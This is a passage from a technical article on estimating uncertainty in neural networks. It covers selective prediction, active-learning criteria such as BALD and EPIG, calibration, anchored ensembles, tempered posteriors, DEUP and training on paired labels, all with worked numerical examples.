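| DCIC | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 similar images, 0.47 very different ones | −0.08 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, a method's success at detection therefore barely predicted how well it found reducible error. Chance variation between training runs cannot explain this, because the excess-risk rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.93. However, the result relies on treating about fifty people's labels as the truth.

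Wizgall and colleagues could check the estimates against exact values. They defined the true epistemic uncertainty as the model's expected excess risk over all the functions that remain plausible after training. For squared error, this is

posterior variance + (model's prediction − posterior mean)²

If the exact posterior has a mean of 9.9 and a variance of 0.01 but a network predicts 9, the expected excess risk is the variance plus the squared difference between the prediction and the posterior mean, or 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. The average rank correlation between the expected excess risk and the methods' estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Every method's estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than the full sum, so the estimates mostly missed the squared difference.

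### Declining to answer

In theory, selective prediction should use total uncertainty rather than epistemic uncertainty alone. If a network is certain that a smudged digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, its epistemic uncertainty is zero, but it will still be wrong half the time, so it should decline this image before an easier one. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* proves that answering inputs in order of increasing expected loss gives the best score, and its experiments with ensembles of decision trees support this result.

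The measure of total uncertainty should also match the loss. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one image, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. The entropies are 0.693 and 0.950 nats, so ranking by entropy puts the second image first for rejection. But if the model picks the most probable label, its chance of error is 50% on the first image and 40% on the second, so someone who only counts errors should reject the first image before the second. With two labels, the common measures always rank images in the same order. Their rankings also hardly differ on CIFAR-10, where the two most probable labels had an average combined probability of 0.989.

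In the ImageNet benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues found that more elaborate methods improved only slightly on a plain network's softmax output. One test measured accuracy on the images a method answered, averaged over every possible share answered. Every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, and only a few beat the plain network. A second test measured how well each method separated right predictions from wrong ones, and most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the plain network's. Two evidential methods did considerably better on this test, but they classified fewer images correctly and lost the advantage when the researchers required similar accuracy.

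Disagreement can still be useful when some errors cost more than others, as in the retinal experiment by Toure and Stephens.

A user may also want to limit both the total loss and the excess risk. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule then declines an input when a weighted sum of its true aleatoric uncertainty and true excess risk is too high, with the excess risk weighted at least as heavily. This is a reason to estimate the two parts separately, but the benefit was small in practice. Even on two datasets where total loss and excess risk clearly ranked the images differently, combining a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible result than using its better single score.

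Total loss and excess risk ranked the images similarly on most of the datasets, which explains the high correlations for selective prediction in the last table. On CIFAR-10H, excess risk made up 69% of the total loss, so ranking images by either gave nearly the same order. On one dataset of tree photographs, excess risk made up only 23% of the total loss for networks trained on the annotators' label frequencies, and the correlation between the two rankings of methods fell to 0.25.

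### Choosing data to label

BALD, the active-learning rule that scores inputs by the epistemic term, mutual information, has led to better predictions than total uncertainty in some experiments. But mutual information is not always the best measure of disagreement for active learning. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* reports consistently lower error in tests on handwritten digits, clothing and several kinds of medical image when the learner used the epistemic measure based on zero-one loss. That measure ignores inputs for which all the sampled networks favour the same label. Since the experiments counted only wrong labels, refining the predicted probabilities for those inputs would have brought little benefit.

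BALD also values information that is irrelevant to the user's predictions, as Young's example with a third region showed. Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, the *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG):

EPIG(x) = E_x*[I(y; y* | x, x*, D)]

Here y is the label the learner could request for input x, and y* is the unknown label of an input x* from the population the user cares about. EPIG is the average information that y gives about y*. If the two labels are independent given the hypothesis, EPIG equals Young's formula for the expected fall in the epistemic term at x*, averaged over that population.

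A variation on Young's example shows how the rules differ. Labels in region B match a hidden bit 90% of the time, and the user wants to predict another label in region B. Labels in region C always match a second, unrelated bit. The values are in nats.

| Label requested from | Total uncertainty | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region B | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.222 |
| Region C | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

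Total uncertainty does not distinguish between the two regions. BALD selects region C, where a label provides one bit of information that is irrelevant to the prediction, while EPIG selects region B. Two labels from region B agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so one gives 0.693 − 0.471 = 0.222 nats of information about the other. Bickford Smith and colleagues reported better predictions with EPIG than with BALD on a range of datasets. EPIG requires a sample of the inputs the user cares about, and its value still depends on the quality of the approximate posterior.

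Knowing the exact excess risk at each input would not be enough to choose well which inputs to label. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on datasets with several human labels for every candidate image, requesting labels where the current network's true excess risk was highest. On the five stable DCIC datasets, the median result was 0.2% worse than choosing at random for networks trained on the annotators' label frequencies, and 4.0% worse for networks trained on one label per image. On the age photographs, the results were 2.8% and 7.5% better than random, respectively. Choosing by ordinary scores, such as the entropy of the prediction, generally worked better on both. An input with a large error may be unlike any other, so correcting it does little for the rest.

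### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar data

A method can improve calibration without getting better at detecting wrong predictions. *Temperature scaling* divides a trained network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. In the ImageNet benchmark, temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation separated right predictions from wrong ones only as well as the plain network did, but had much lower calibration errors. Both methods used held-out data from the same source as the test images.

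Mucsányi and colleagues then tested calibration on slightly corrupted images. It generally held up on ImageNet but became much worse on CIFAR-10 for several methods, including the plain network. They suggest that ImageNet's training photographs may be varied enough to make the corruptions matter less. On nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks, the rankings of methods on the two datasets correlated below 0.5, so results on small images are poor predictors of results on larger ones.

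Calibration error is an average over the test set, so it can be low even when a network is badly calibrated on a small group of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network is 90% confident about every scan. It correctly classifies 90% of scans from familiar machines, which make up 99% of the test set, and 50% of scans from a new machine, which make up the rest. Its overall accuracy is 89.6%, so its calibration error is only 0.004. On scans from the new machine alone, the error is 0.4.

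The corrupted photographs also belonged to classes the networks had been trained on. For an object from a new class, every label is wrong. A softmax classifier with ten labels must give at least one of them a probability of 0.1 or more, so its calibration error on such objects is at least 0.1, however well calibrated it is on its training classes.

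## Estimating the error that a concentrated posterior leaves out

Recalibrating a network changes how confident its predictions are, but it does not bring back hypotheses that training discarded or reveal an error that every network shares. Some remedies for these problems change how the networks are trained or how Bayes' rule weighs the data. Others measure the error directly, which usually requires extra labels.

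### Keeping hypotheses that training discards

In the earlier example of four measurements that average 10, the noise and the prior each have a variance of 1, and the exact posterior has a mean of 8 and a variance of 0.2. Every member of an ensemble trained with the penalty equivalent to that prior converges to 8, so the ensemble has no spread.

An *anchored ensemble* pulls each member towards a different point. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, draw a random set of weights from the prior for each network, called its anchor, and penalise the distance from the anchor. For regression, each network minimises

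Σ (label − prediction)² + Σ_i (σ² / τ_i²) × (w_i − a_i)²

where σ² is the noise variance, w_i is a weight, a_i is its anchor and τ_i² is its prior variance. In the example, a member with anchor a arrives at (4 × 10 + a)/5 = 8 + a/5. The members' variance is therefore 1/25 = 0.04, which is better than zero but only a fifth of the exact value.

Pearce and colleagues prove that anchoring generally underestimates the variance when the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian in the weights. The estimate is exact in two cases. The first is weights that do not affect the fit to the training data, such as those attached to the corner pixels that are black in every handwritten digit. These weights stay at their anchors, so they keep their full prior spread. The second is when the data fix a combination of weights, such as their sum, and leave the rest free. Pearce and colleagues argue that real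 networks partly meet these conditions, and report an advantage over ordinary ensembles. But the proofs do not apply directly to networks, because a network's likelihood is not Gaussian in its weights.

*Randomised prior functions* put the random part in a separate network. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build each member as follows:

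1. Make a noisy copy of the training data.
2. Pair a trainable network with a second network whose random weights never change.
3. Train the first network so that the sum of the two outputs fits the noisy data.

Near the training data, the trainable network learns to offset the fixed one, so the members' predictions agree. Elsewhere, the fixed networks can make the predictions differ. In the measurement example, the noisy labels add a variance of 4/25 = 0.16 to the 0.04 from the random priors, for a total of exactly 0.2. Osband and colleagues prove that this match holds for linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, but they have no such guarantee for neural networks.

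Osband and colleagues designed the method for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If the program has never received a reward, the members of an ordinary ensemble may all predict zero everywhere, so their predictions give no signal to explore. The fixed networks make that agreement unlikely in situations the program has not encountered. They report that the method did significantly better than ensembles without a prior and, in deep reinforcement learning, better than pulling the weights towards random values.

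Both methods depend on the prior. Even when the variance in the measurement example is exactly right, the members are still centred on 8, which is 4.5 standard deviations from the true value.

Developers can also reward networks for disagreeing on inputs that have no labels:

loss = average log loss on labelled examples − λ × disagreement on unlabelled inputs

where λ sets the size of the reward. In Young's hidden-bit example, two networks trained this way can move to opposite certain predictions in region B, which gives the correct epistemic estimate of 0.693 nats. But if labels there match the bit only 90% of the time, the correct value is 0.368, and the same training still pushes the estimate towards 0.693. No labels in region B show the networks where to stop. The method therefore assumes that the developer has chosen the right inputs and a suitable λ.

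Forcing ensemble members to disagree has had mixed results. The conflictual ensemble described earlier, whose members each favour a different class, improved detection of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 but worsened it on MNIST. Gillis and Trappenberg list other versions, including one that pushes several last layers to compute different functions, and name diversity on shifted data as an open research direction.

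### Softening a concentrated posterior

A *tempered posterior* gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

p_η(h | D) ∝ p(h) × p(D | h)^η

This flattens the posterior, whereas the cold posteriors discussed earlier sharpen it. Tempering can fix a posterior that has the right centre but the wrong width. In the earlier example, the model assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 9, so its intervals are too narrow. With a flat prior, η = 1/9 corrects this by making them three times as wide, but finding this value requires knowing the true variance or estimating it from the data.

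Tempering helps less when the observer of a fair coin considers only two possible chances of heads, 10% and 80%. The table assumes that exactly half of the tosses land heads, and its last two columns are in nats.

| η | Tosses | Posterior probability of 80% | Epistemic term | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.9999994 | 0.0000006 | 0.223 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.808 | 0.170 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.9999994 | 0.0000006 | 0.223 |

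After 50 tosses, the tempered posterior is less certain and predicts better. After 500, it supports the same wrong conclusion, because η = 0.1 makes ten tosses count as one. Tempering also overstates epistemic uncertainty when the model is correct. For a coin of unknown bias, η = 0.1 raises the epistemic term after 100 tosses from about 0.005 nats to about 0.05, although the data are the same.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, the posterior moved to ever more complex curves. They proposed learning η from the data, which gave encouraging results on those problems. One version of their method scores each η by the log loss of the individual hypotheses on the next example, averaged over the tempered posterior. This would not help the coin's observer, because the 80% hypothesis has an average loss of 0.916 nats and the 10% hypothesis 1.204, so the best score would go to whichever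 η concentrates the posterior on the 80% hypothesis fastest.

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that the observer keeps without ranking them by probability. Each prediction becomes a range from the lowest to the highest probability that the distributions give an outcome. In credal deep ensembles, one of the methods Gillis and Trappenberg list, the networks predict intervals.

Whether a set of distributions reveals this error depends on which distributions it contains. Suppose the coin's observer considers every prior that gives the 80% hypothesis a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. After 50 tosses, the predicted chance of heads ranges only from 79.996% to 80%, because all these priors lead to the same wrong hypothesis. The observer could instead allow for errors in the hypotheses by considering every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the original prediction and ε to any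 distribution. With ε = 0.1, a prediction of 80% becomes a range of 72% to 82%, which still excludes the true probability. With ε = 0.4, the range is 48% to 88%, which includes it. But the observer needs a reason to choose 0.4, and a range that wide may not settle a decision.

### Predicting excess risk

Labelled examples kept out of training can reveal an error that all the networks share. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, use them to estimate excess risk. Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, first computes the trained network's loss on each held-out example. It then trains a second model to predict that loss from the input, and subtracts an estimate of the noise:

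estimated excess risk = predicted loss − estimated noise

Suppose the network predicts 8 for an input where the true value is 10, and five held-out measurements give 9, 9, 10, 11 and 11. The squared errors are 1, 1, 4, 9 and 9, and their average is 4.8. The sample variance of the measurements, which divides by four instead of five, is 1. The estimated excess risk is 4.8 − 1 = 3.8, close to the true excess risk of (10 − 8)² = 4.

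The noise estimate has to come from repeated measurements or from knowledge of the instrument. A variance the network learns includes the network's own error, so subtracting it would hide that error again. If no noise estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues subtract nothing and treat the predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate. This works for ranking inputs if the noise is about the same for all of them.

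They tested the method on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. To get losses on unfamiliar images without outside data, they trained networks on some of the classes and recorded their losses on the rest. The second model also received an estimate of how common similar images were in training, and a variance from another uncertainty method. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual losses on unfamiliar images, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble. Both methods detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.933. The experiment ignored label noise, so it tested the predicted loss but not the subtraction.

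The second model can learn only from the errors in its training data. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which applies the method to ranking shares, points out that this model learns the average loss over the market conditions in those data. Suppose the loss is 1 in calm markets and 5 in a crisis, the inputs look the same in both, and a tenth of the examples come from a crisis. The model then predicts a loss of 1.4 in both conditions, which is far too low when a crisis begins.

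### Two labels for the same input

Subtracting noise requires knowing how much labels vary for a single input, and one label per input cannot show this. Suppose a bag contains either fair coins only, or equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins that look identical. If an observer tosses each coin once, half of the tosses land heads with either bag, however many coins there are. Tossing each coin twice gives different results:

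| Result of two tosses | Fair coins | Two-headed and two-tailed coins |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Two tails | 25% | 50% |

If a coin's chance of heads is θ, one toss lands heads with probability θ and two tosses both land heads with probability θ². If we toss each coin only once, we can therefore estimate only the average of θ over the bag. If we toss each coin twice, we can also estimate the average of θ², and subtracting the square of the average θ gives the variance of θ. The variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coins and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the others.

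Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use this idea to train networks. The network learns to predict two independent labels for each input, and it receives the first label before predicting the second. If it has already learned the true label distribution, the first label is of no use. If it cannot tell apart inputs that have different distributions, the first label helps. The variance for label y is

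V(y) = p(y) × [p(y again | first label was y) − p(y)]

For the two-headed and two-tailed coins, this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. No label is needed at prediction time, because the network can take each possible answer in turn as the first one.

If the predictions for pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability, over all the inputs that get the same output. The proof holds for any true distribution, even one the network cannot represent. V also limits how many of those inputs can have a large gap. When V is 0.002, for example, the true probability is within 0.2 of the prediction for at least 95% of them.

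The main test used CIFAR-10H, whose images have about fifty human labels each. In a harder version, Johnson and colleagues added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares the estimated variance with the actual squared error, both summed over the classes. The last two rows use the same network design.

| Method | Estimate | Actual error | Estimate, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
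|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Single network, labels treated separately | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Single network, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled in the harder version while its variance stayed the same. The network trained on pairs estimated the error about correctly in both versions. Since the network in the second row had the same design and also saw two labels per image, the improvement comes from predicting the two labels jointly.

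The guarantee depends on calibration, which is harder to achieve for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of pi. It filtered out false statements at least as well as the other methods they tried. But its confidence score, which should never exceed 1, was around 10,000 for a few malformed sentences.

### More than two labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels. Ordinary calibration requires, for example, that half of the cases to which a model assigns a 50% probability turn out positive. *Higher-order calibration* applies to a model that predicts a spread of possible label distributions. It requires that, among inputs that get the same prediction, the spread of true label distributions matches the predicted one.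 When this holds, the aleatoric term equals the average true noise for those inputs, and the epistemic term measures how much their true distributions differ.

An existing classifier can gain this property without retraining. The developer groups images by the classifier's output, collects k labels for each image in a calibration set, and records each label's share of an image's k labels. The collection of these shares across a group's calibration images becomes the prediction for every image in that group.

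The squared-error measure of noise is the probability that two labels differ, so two labels are enough to estimate it, but entropy needs more. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but computing it from the observed proportions of heads and tails gives an average of 0.347 with two tosses and 0.640 with ten. In an experiment on CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues found that estimates of noise kept improving well beyond two labels. The images with the largest epistemic share were mostly unusual views that people recognised easily, while those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

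The number of images needed grows quickly with the number of labels per image. With ten classes, there are 55 possible sets of shares for two labels and 92,378 for ten. Even with two labels, the theorem requires about 8,200 images in each group to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The experiment had 5,000 calibration images for 100 groups, an average of 50 per group, so the theorem does not guarantee its good results.

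Some labels, such as whether a patient recovers, also cannot be collected more than once. When experts supply the labels, the method measures how much the model differs from the experts. If all the experts make the same mistake about an image, a model that repeats it has a measured error of zero on that image.

### Testing whether more of the same data would help

Before paying for more data, a developer may want to know whether data from the usual source can help at all. Young's proposed test assumes that they cannot, because the hypotheses make identical predictions wherever training data occur and differ only at the input in question. Under that assumption, more training data never lower the epistemic term on average, so a clear fall in that term disproves the assumption.

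The test simulates many datasets of a smaller and a larger size, computes the exact epistemic term for each, and compares the two averages. It rejects the assumption if the average falls by more than

log M × [√(log(2/α) / 2m₁) + √(log(2/α) / 2m₂)]

where M is the number of hypotheses, m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of simulated datasets of each size, and α is the highest acceptable chance of a false rejection. With two hypotheses, 8,000 datasets of each size and α = 0.05, the average has to fall by more than 0.02105 nats.

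Young ran the test ten times on each of two controls, comparing datasets of 2 and 24 examples. In the first control, the two hypotheses were Gaussian processes that differed only outside the range of the data. The average changed by 0.00000 nats, and the test never rejected the null hypothesis. In the second control, one process had four times the variance of the other everywhere, so the two could be distinguished from the training data. The average fell by 0.0359 nats, and the test rejected the null hypothesis all ten times.

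More data may still help when the curve is flat, because the term may be falling too slowly to see. In the noisy hidden-bit example where one training example in 1,000 comes from region B, going from 2 to 24 examples lowers the term by only about 0.005 nats. The test would almost certainly not detect this drop, yet 10,000 examples reduce the term from 0.368 to less than 0.02 nats. More data may also help when the curve rises. For another pair of processes, which differed in how quickly their curves varied, the term rose until there were about 12 examples and then fell.

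The test also needs a known prior and the exact epistemic term, which are available for simulated problems but not for an ordinary trained network. Replacing the exact term with an ensemble's disagreement would bring back the original problem, since training alone can shrink that disagreement. Young leaves open whether even weaker evidence is possible in that case.

### Where there are no data

Suppose a hospital has no labelled scans from its new scanner, and a network gives a new scan a 99% chance of showing disease. The prediction is almost perfect if the scan does show disease and badly wrong if it does not. If the hospital's observations so far are the same in both cases, any method applied to them gives the same estimate of the error. Randomised priors could make networks disagree about the scan, and a credal set could widen the prediction to cover every probability from 0 to 1, but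 neither would show which case is true.

The hospital can find out by labeling some of the new scans or by justifying an assumption that connects them to the old ones. For example, it could show that both machines produce the same image of the same patient.
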